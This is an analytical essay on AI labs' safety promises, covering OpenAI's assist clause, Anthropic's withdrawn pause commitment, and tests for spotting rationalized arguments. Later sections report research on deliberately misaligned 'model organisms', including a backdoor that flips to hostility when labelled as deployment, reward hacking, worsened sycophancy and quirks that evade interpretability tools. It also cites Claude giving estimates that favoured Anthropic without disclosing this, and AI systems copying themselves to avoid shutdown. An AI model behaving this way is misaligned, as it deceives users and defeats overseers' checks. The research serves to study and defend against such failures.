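By March 2026, some people were arguing that OpenAI had already met the condition for standing down. The argument holds only if a careful rival is ahead and likely to build AGI within two years. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. The case grew stronger in August, when Altman said in an interview cited by Not For Private Gain that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, and Anthropic was about level with OpenAI, Anthropic very probably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

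It is harder to show that Anthropic was ahead in the sense OpenAI meant, because the lead kept changing. OpenAI declared an internal emergency in late 2025 in response to competition from Google. In December, its GPT-5.2 put it back on top of many benchmarks, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026) recounts that by the following September, the Financial Times was describing the release of GPT-6 Astra as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," and the company said the new model outperformed every rival.

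A company that stopped competing and assisted the leader whenever it fell behind on benchmarks would have joined Google at one point and Anthropic at another. Public benchmarks also leave out unreleased models, which matter most for judging who will reach AGI first. Axios reports that Anthropic reached $30 billion a year in revenue, its target for the end of 2026, eight months early, but a company can sell more AI without being closer to AGI.

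So the evidence that the trigger was met is fairly strong if a rival only has to be close to AGI, and weak if it has to be clearly ahead. The Charter's wording allows either reading. In 2018 a two-year forecast may have seemed a good way to identify a single leader, but by 2026 several companies could plausibly meet it at once.

There is no public record of OpenAI's board, or any outside body, formally assessing the trigger. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee would be a natural choice to do this. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and that nobody had pushed back, so it has at least some influence. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff for overseeing the company.

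Most of them would also be judging a company they oversee. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano wrote the essay on integrity and joined the board in September.

### Dead letter, live promise or statement of intent

In 2026, OpenAI seems to have stopped thinking about the clause. In June, it said in its public policy agenda (2026) that the five new principles guide its work. Fortune quotes Altman saying of his rivals, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." He might say the same if the promise were still in force, because OpenAI would be free to compete hard until a rival met the condition. But if OpenAI took the promise seriously, it would need to know when a rival had met the condition, and it has shown no sign of checking.

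The clause could still be in force in a limited sense. OpenAI has never withdrawn it, and a board that believed no careful rival was clearly ahead could honestly conclude that the clause did not yet apply. That conclusion would be more convincing if the board had written down its reasons. Without them, nobody can tell whether the board considered the question or never asked it.

The promise may also have done some good without ever taking effect. It gave Amodei specific words to defend in 2019 and two attorneys general something to demand in 2025. It may have encouraged OpenAI's staff to see another lab's success as compatible with their own mission. But it probably also helped OpenAI win the trust of researchers and officials who might otherwise have been more wary, and that trust was harmful if the company never intended to keep the promise.

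The public evidence suggests that the clause is a statement of intent that OpenAI no longer uses to make decisions. Some of its leaders probably meant it in 2018, since Amodei's fight over the Microsoft deal is hard to explain if nobody took the clause seriously. But they never turned it into a procedure that could survive a change of leaders or incentives.

OpenAI could show that the promise still applies by releasing a dated assessment of whether any rival meets the condition, or a plan for what assistance would involve. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to address the clause in the first annual mission report required by the restructuring agreements. Internal records from before 2026 would be better evidence than a new statement, which the company could write to answer its critics. Former employees could also say whether the clause affected their decision to join, and whether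 managers ever cited it when choosing what to build.

A share sale would be a harder test of whether the promise still counts. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner, and American law requires companies selling shares to disclose the main risks to investors. A promise to stop competing with Anthropic or Google, if still in force, would be a major risk to anyone buying the shares. If the prospectus warns that OpenAI may have to honor the promise, then at least the company's lawyers believe it still applies.

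## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks published in September 2023, included a promise to pause under stated conditions. Anthropic later withdrew the promise openly and gave its reasons, which OpenAI has not done with its assist clause. The RSP was the first framework of its kind published by an AI company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

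### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have the next level of safeguards ready before it went further. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the central sentence, in which Anthropic promised to stop building larger models, or hold back their release, if its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such models could do.

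From the start, Anthropic could get out of its promise by amending the policy or, in an "extreme emergency", by loosening its restrictions. Its example of an emergency was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help stop that actor.

In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic greatly widened this escape clause. The clause now applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk it added would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

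The original clause was meant for a bad actor, but an ordinary competitor could meet the conditions of the new one. Any developer can also use the argument about extra risk. If five developers are about to pass a threshold together, each can correctly say that it adds little to the danger, even if the total danger is very large.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after missing the old deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It gave a reason for each change. For the last, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that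 the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards.

### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It also stopped promising to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, and instead recommended that the whole industry do so. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that requirement too.

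Anthropic kept the officer responsible for the policy and the anonymous channel for reporting violations. It also added two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though it does not treat them as hard commitments.

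Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the main reason for the withdrawal. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. This reasoning is a form of the race argument, so it depends on the same premises about rivals and influence.

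Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the old policy. The company had expected the thresholds to create agreement about when AI was dangerous, but it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly. The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and RAND, a research organization, had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

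That June, Anthropic again called on AI developers to establish a way to collectively slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). It repeated its warning that slowing down alone could backfire.

### When Anthropic must still delay

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to delay development in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing. The table gives the terms. The last row describes a situation that the appendix leaves out.

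| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
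| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one has weak safeguards | Nothing in the appendix requires a delay |

The situation in the last row is what worries people most about a race. The appendix requires a delay when Anthropic is far ahead or everyone else is careful, which is when a delay would set it back least. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

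Both duties to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if the rate of progress in AI doubles, probably because of AI's own contribution. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, so a year at double the rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

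In July, Anthropic explained that AI assistance does not meet the second condition if the overall rate of progress stays the same. Suppose researchers without AI could now achieve only a threefold gain in a year, and AI tools brought that back up to ninefold. AI would then be responsible for much of the progress, but progress would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate suggests that progress will continue as before instead of accelerating.

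Other revisions since February have been smaller. In April, Anthropic stated more clearly that it was free to pause even when the policy did not require it. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4, which does not restore the promise to pause, was still listed as the current policy on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

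### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. He gives his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

He thinks the old policy worked well when it set a goal that was hard but achievable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards. That required busy people in many departments to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without a public commitment.

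The next level required protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the thresholds for that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement did not apply soon. He compares this to a 5K race, which people run faster when trying to beat their own record than the world record.

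He also argues that the promise distorted the company's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, at enormous cost. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he expected Risk Reports to be more honest if nothing drastic followed from their conclusions. His account is an insider's testimony that a heavy penalty can pressure people to deny that a commitment has been triggered.

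Karnofsky's other main objection is that a pause would probably have persuaded nobody. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the area between these points a grey zone and expects models to stay in it for a long time. A company that paused on entering it would seem to be raising a false alarm. Its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire people, and some would treat the pause as an opportunity.

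Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document about the circumstances that would call for one, but very little confidence that he could write them down precisely enough for a commitment. Until he publishes the document, outsiders can't hold anyone to it. He accepts that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but thinks the greater danger is a company bound to do something that no longer makes anyone safer.

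### The people who relied on the promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, agrees that the old policy was unworkable but objects to how Anthropic's staff had described it. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds.

In one public exchange, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said that he had only been explaining what the conditions were, and that nobody should take this as a claim that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share her private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later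 and shares them.

Hubinger's explanation fits his literal words, but the person was asking what Anthropic would do, and a commitment that the company can cancel at will is little evidence of that. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger himself had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

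Habryka had also said for years that no fast-moving AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and employees told him he did not know enough about security. He thinks the promise affected other people's strategies. When he warned that China would steal any powerful model the United States built, some replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. His account relies partly on private conversations, but if it is right, it supports both sides, because the goal was as unrealistic as Karnofsky says and Anthropic had been told so before it gave up.

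Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and could not recall coming across such promises himself. He had joined Anthropic recently, and his earlier writing had mentioned escape clauses, as even Habryka acknowledged. Several people in the discussion said others had made career decisions because of the promise, but gave few details.

Another critic, who writes as aysja, argued that if the pressure Karnofsky described, the prospect of a costly pause, made it hard for Anthropic to assess its models honestly, that is a reason to doubt that the company can govern itself. Its profits and caution will conflict again under the new policy, she argued, and nothing will then require it to stop. She also showed that Anthropic had considered and rejected something close to its 2026 argument in 2023, by quoting the first version of the policy, in which the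 company had said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change early and agrees that it should not pause merely because it once said it would. But he expects "others are worse" to become an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk, because there will nearly always be a less careful competitor. Under the new policy, if Anthropic justifies a decision largely by pointing to its rivals, it must describe how they compare and what it has done to seek regulation. Its board and the Trust must also approve the report. These rules make the excuse more visible and somewhat harder to use, but they don't limit how much risk it can be used to justify.

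### How GovAI's researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund first reacted to version 3.0 rather negatively, mainly because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They wrote that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting to high risk would not get the same attention. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

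They became more positive after studying the details. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because a company that planned to use the clause would be tempted to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

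This outside support is useful, but it does not depend on the promise having been worthless. The two had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they felt they had lost little. They also identified an important change in Anthropic's default, which used to be strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. As a result, when the evidence about rivals is unclear, the rule now favors going ahead rather than caution.

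The three options also leave out some middle ground between keeping the promise and dropping it. Williams and Freund themselves thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

### The promise about the frontier

Some of the anger about version 3.0 came from people who felt that Anthropic had misled them before. Many of them had believed that it would not advance the frontier by releasing models more capable than anyone else's. Ruben Bloom, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about the company. After Anthropic abandoned that idea, the Responsible Scaling Policy became the reason not to worry. One participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's post claimed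 that Dario Amodei had told early investors the same thing about the frontier. By early 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models and programming tools were clearly at the front.

People dispute whether this was ever a promise. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it never made one, and he allows that the idea may have grown as people repeated it. Habryka believes employees did make such promises but concedes that most of the evidence is private. Anthropic's published comments in 2023 about holding back Claude and its research were milder, since they described the company's conduct at the time without promising anything about the future.

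A company can still be responsible for a belief it did not state, if it knows that people are relying on the belief, benefits from this and does nothing to correct them. Mowshowitz thinks all of this was true of Anthropic. He held the belief himself, and he says that people used it to decide whether to support the company. The benefit is easy to see, since researchers who feared a race would have been more willing to work there. It is harder for outsiders to establish what the leaders knew, so this case is much weaker than the one about pausing, which Anthropic promised in writing.

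### Revision or rationalization

Anthropic made the promise partly to guard against its own future excuses, which raises the question of whether its 2026 reasons for withdrawing it were such excuses. Some of the evidence favors the company. It announced the change before any model had, by its own assessment, crossed a threshold that would have forced it to stop. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy. Karnofsky had argued for the change for a year, so it was not a sudden reaction to one inconvenient test. Several of Anthropic's harshest critics, who have no stake in its profits, agree that the old promise was unworkable.

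The early announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company looking for an excuse would also prefer to change the rules early. Breaking a promise just as it takes effect is more embarrassing. Anthropic also had little margin when it changed the rules. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model did not cross the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself. It would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

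It also matters whether Anthropic had learned something since 2023. It does seem to have discovered how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it ran expensive trials and still could not tell. The political climate had changed too. But competition was not a new concern, since METR had discussed careless rivals when it introduced such policies and Anthropic had written a clause about a reckless one. The security problem was not new either. Karnofsky writes that he already thought security against states was out of reach if powerful AI came soon, but supported the goal in the hope of working something out later. So Anthropic already knew about the reason it emphasized most, and the strongest new reason, the difficulty of measurement, supports better measurement and clearer thresholds.

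The change was very much in Anthropic's interest, which counts against the company. The old promise could have stopped its growth for years, and it filed to sell shares eight months after dropping the promise. One reader of Karnofsky's post was astonished that so few replies mentioned the money that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to make when Anthropic went public. Anthropic also decided for itself whether to make the change. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outsider had to consent, and the lack of that requirement is the most important way the promise fell short of a binding one.

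According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of its Roadmap goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and tested it against the combined efforts of hundreds of outside participants. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that people work harder toward achievable goals, though Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself.

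Mowshowitz proposed a harder test. If Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so, he would publicly admit that he had been wrong about the excuse. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November may be a small step toward this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with the model's safety and security by January, and that it is moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. It did all this without a binding promise, as Karnofsky would have hoped. But its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. Two days later, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still described the company's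 record as mixed, saying that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

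## Tests for telling a sound argument from a rationalization

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause looked partly like a lesson learned and partly like an excuse, and many reversal arguments are a similar mix. A listener can ask seven questions whose answers tend to differ between sound arguments and rationalizations.

A test is useful only if sound arguments pass it more often than rationalizations do. If 80% of sound arguments pass a test and 40% of rationalizations do, a pass doubles the odds that an argument is sound. Passing three such tests would raise the odds from even to eight to one, a probability of 89%, if the results were independent. They usually aren't, because a speaker who expects the tests can prepare for all of them.

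### Did the argument come before the decision?

One test is whether the reasons given for a decision came before it. If a town buys land for a stadium in March and commissions a study of the economic benefits in June, it did not buy the land because of the study. A reviewer can apply this test by comparing the reasons people give now with those in emails, minutes and other dated records from before the decision. New reasons deserve more scrutiny, especially if nobody mentions the old ones any more.

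Records are better evidence than recollections. Lewis imagines Oliver insisting that he committed to the opera only after judging in good faith that it was best for human welfare. Lewis thinks that many, perhaps most, such claims are mistaken, but that it is hard to tell which.

Checking whether an argument came before the decision can fail in both directions. Altman made the race argument in 2015, before OpenAI existed, but someone who is eager to start a company can be biased while still deciding whether to start it. Other people decide for a bad reason and later find a good one, which then has to be judged on its merits.

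### When a premise changed, did the conclusion move?

One of Lewis's warning signs is that someone changes her mind about one matter but not about closely related ones. If Eleanor becomes convinced that the far future matters most, her donations and career plans should probably change. If she keeps both and finds new reasons for them, she should suspect herself of rationalizing.

A listener can write out an argument's premises, mark any that have changed in the last few years, and check whether the plan changed too. Rotblat passes this test, since he joined the bomb project because of Germany and left when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. A developer that cited idle chips in 2023 as a reason to move fast should have found that reason much weaker by 2026, when hardly any chips were idle.

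Someone can reasonably keep a plan after one of its premises fails if other premises support it. Lewis also allows that people may stay in a career because it suits them or because leaving would be expensive. But losing a premise should still lower their confidence. If a strategist called a premise essential and is just as confident after it fails, either it was never essential or she is not responding to the evidence.

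### Do people who met the ideas in a different order agree?

Lewis suggests comparing people who knew the opera before they thought about human welfare with people who thought about welfare first. If the first group is much more likely to say the opera is best for welfare, at least one group is probably biased. A similar survey could cover AI researchers. It might find, for example, that 25% of those who studied the race argument before any company offered them a job accept it, compared with 80% of those who took the job first.

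A gap like that would not show which group was wrong, because insiders may have learned something at work, and companies tend to hire people who already agree with them. Lewis therefore also suggests looking at which way people move. If the best thinkers tend to leave the opera for malaria charities, that is evidence against the opera. With AI companies, the listener has to allow for pay. If a professor triples her salary by joining one, her move is little evidence that its strategy is right. An employee's resignation is stronger evidence against the strategy if he gives up shares to leave. But people quit for many reasons, so a few famous resignations don't establish a trend.

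### If safety were the aim, is this the best action or only the preferred one?

This test involves listing ways to reach the goal before looking at the preferred plan. Donors with $1 billion for AI safety might list university research, a campaign for regulation, better security at existing developers and a new frontier company, then estimate what each would achieve. Someone who argues for the new company by comparing it only with doing nothing has skipped this step.

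Lewis describes how effective altruists point out that poverty charities do some good for the far future, remark that working on the far future directly is speculative, and stop there. But the long-term effects of poverty charities are speculative too, and few people go on to show that they are less so. Lewis sees this as a sign of motivated stopping.

The details of a plan can also show whether its stated purpose is the real one. Lewis argues that if people valued animal charities mainly for their effect on the far future, they would look for the animal programs that affect it most. Yet they usually recommend the programs they would choose for the animals' sake. Similarly, a company that trains frontier models to support safety research should choose which models to train based on what the researchers need to learn. If it makes the same choices as a purely commercial rival, safety probably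 doesn't determine them.

The person listing the alternatives can leave out the strongest ones, so it helps to let a critic add some. The test is also too strict for an argument that claims only that an action is worth taking, since that can be true even if another action would be better.

### What observation, written down now, would change the plan?

A useful answer gives a measurement, a date, a judge and a consequence. For example, a developer could write, "If an outside auditor finds that fewer than two of our five main rivals have adopted our security standard by June 2027, we will not train a larger model that year." The developer should also record how likely it thinks this outcome is, because a condition that its own staff consider 1% likely hardly limits the company.

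People can defeat this test by naming an observation that will never be made, or by naming a realistic one and explaining it away when it comes. Sometimes an honest strategist can't give a good answer because the outcome she fears would come without warning. She can still pick an earlier step in her argument, such as a prediction about how rivals will behave, and say what would show it was wrong.

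### Would a competent judge with no stake accept it?

The judge should see the whole argument and the evidence behind it, and should receive the same fee whatever she concludes. Ideally, critics should choose half of what she reads, because she can't notice an omission that nobody tells her about. The main difficulty is finding an impartial judge, since most people who know enough to judge a frontier developer's strategy have worked for one, compete with one or have publicly criticized one.

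An AI model asked to judge an argument can be biased toward its maker. In a summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes a test in which Claude estimated the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it did not disclose the bias. A listener can reduce this problem by asking models from several companies without telling them whose argument it is.

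### Can the action be undone?

One test is to work out, before acting, how hard it would be to undo the action, how long that would take and who would have to agree. A company can switch off a chatbot within minutes, but it can't recall model weights that it has published.

Actions that seem reversible often become irreversible. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". He could easily have shot the first dozen, but the population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland. A new AI product can become just as hard to remove once millions of customers and a company's revenue depend on it.

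### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each take an action alone, whoever is most optimistic about it decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many Australians could have imported rabbits, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea.

Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

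1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If five people who are neither selfish nor biased each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. With ten people it is 65%, and with 20 it is 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues also model how far people misjudge an act's value. If the act's true value is −1 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of thinking the act is good. The chance that at least one of four people thinks so is about 50%.

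A similar problem affects auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner paid too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. People who can act alone should likewise ask what they would believe if everyone else had considered the act and decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally common, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if she estimates the act's value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people are able to act, and to 1 when four are.

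Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can do this by sharing their evidence, by adjusting their estimates as auction bidders do, or by leaving the decision to the group while keeping their own opinions. A majority vote works well if people's errors are independent. With five voters who each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least three are wrong is only 0.9%. But five developers who all trust the same flawed safety test could unanimously approve a disaster.

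Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to take an action because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who refused to build frontier AI for fear of the consequences, so it would probably favor going ahead.

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can spoil a good plan. If a pause holds only while all five developers take part, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to leave, the pause has a 41% chance of collapsing. So the curse can be a reason to distrust a developer that abandons a joint pause as well as one that releases a dangerous model.

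*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may be true and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include the public. They also suggest that past scholars were often too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. That defense is weaker for frontier developers, whose investors and customers reward them for moving first.

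### Whether such habits reduce bias

Telling people to be fair does not seem to help much. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants in all, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, prompting participants to consider the opposite possibility, either through instructions or through materials that made it more obvious, reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

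Listing the weaknesses of one's own case can have a large effect. Babcock and colleagues had some of the students bargaining over the Texas collision do this. Only one of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 that bargained in the ordinary way. Merely warning people about the bias had not helped. The likely reason is that someone who already thinks she is fair sees nothing to correct, whereas listing weaknesses makes her notice facts she had overlooked.

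People's estimates tend to drift toward the first number they hear, called an anchor, because it brings to mind facts that fit it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer similarly found in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that experts who listed arguments against the anchor were less affected by it. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, meaning that neither changed the size of the other. A board that hears a chief executive's risk estimate before making its own could list arguments against it, but it would do better to write down its own estimate first.

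These results come from short tasks and do not always carry over to real work. Practicing lawyers who thought about what could go wrong in their own cases did not become better at predicting the outcomes. A list of weaknesses can also be a formality. A developer's staff could easily write down ten small problems with their strategy and feel more confident for having been thorough.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean, which makes the result harder for either side to dismiss. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for weeks of discussion. Views changed little. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. But the discussions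 identified future evidence that both sides thought would matter, such as independent tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

### A safety method that improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, is a good case for the tests because it made AI both easier to control and easier to sell. Paul Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and he still defended that work when he reviewed it in early 2023. He argued that researchers had to put basic safety methods into practice before they could study harder problems, and that others would have developed the method anyway once it became commercially important. He also used a form of the overhang argument, saying that if developers avoided the method, people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more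 abrupt later.

Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka thought the effect was much larger, arguing that human feedback was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success and that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of $10 billion in extra investment in AI. After a long exchange, Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. They still disagreed about how much of this to attribute to human feedback.

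Christiano also admitted a mistake. Human feedback was meant to support more advanced safety research, which he had expected to start working on models about 100 times smaller than it needed. Researchers would therefore have lost less than he had thought by waiting for someone else to develop the method. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, though it did not change his overall conclusion. Although he was judging his own career, he gave numbers that a critic could dispute, and Habryka disputed them.

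### Training a model to misbehave

Deliberately training an AI model to deceive people or pursue a harmful goal looks reckless, but Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic argued for it in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They call such models "model organisms", after the animals biologists use to study disease. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the work to giving mice a disease in a laboratory to understand the disease.

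The argument for training a model to deceive has few steps. A model that deceives people well would also hide that it does, so researchers can't easily tell whether their methods for catching deception work. If they trained the model to deceive, they already know what those methods should find. In one proposed experiment, researchers give a model a hidden instruction to tell users that it hates them. They then train it to be helpful, labeling every conversation as training. Afterward they change the label to deployment and see whether the hostile behavior returns.

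The proposal also specifies results that would count against the fears behind it. If ordinary training removed the deception from every such model, that would be evidence that AI systems are unlikely to turn on their developers in this way. If researchers found it very hard to create misaligned models, alignment would look easier than expected. The second inference is weaker, because the researchers might not be very good at creating such models, or a capable model might already be hiding its deception.

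*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used several methods to train deliberately misaligned models to be more consistent. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded, in 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs. A developer who tried these methods only on well-behaved models might never have discovered that they can worsen sycophancy.

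Later research has weakened the claim that these models are good stand-ins for naturally misaligned ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training techniques and matched the models so that each quirk appeared about equally often across techniques. Even so, tools for reading a model's internal activity found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's original training, which is the more realistic technique. A tool that does well on an ordinary model organism may therefore miss the same fault in a real product.

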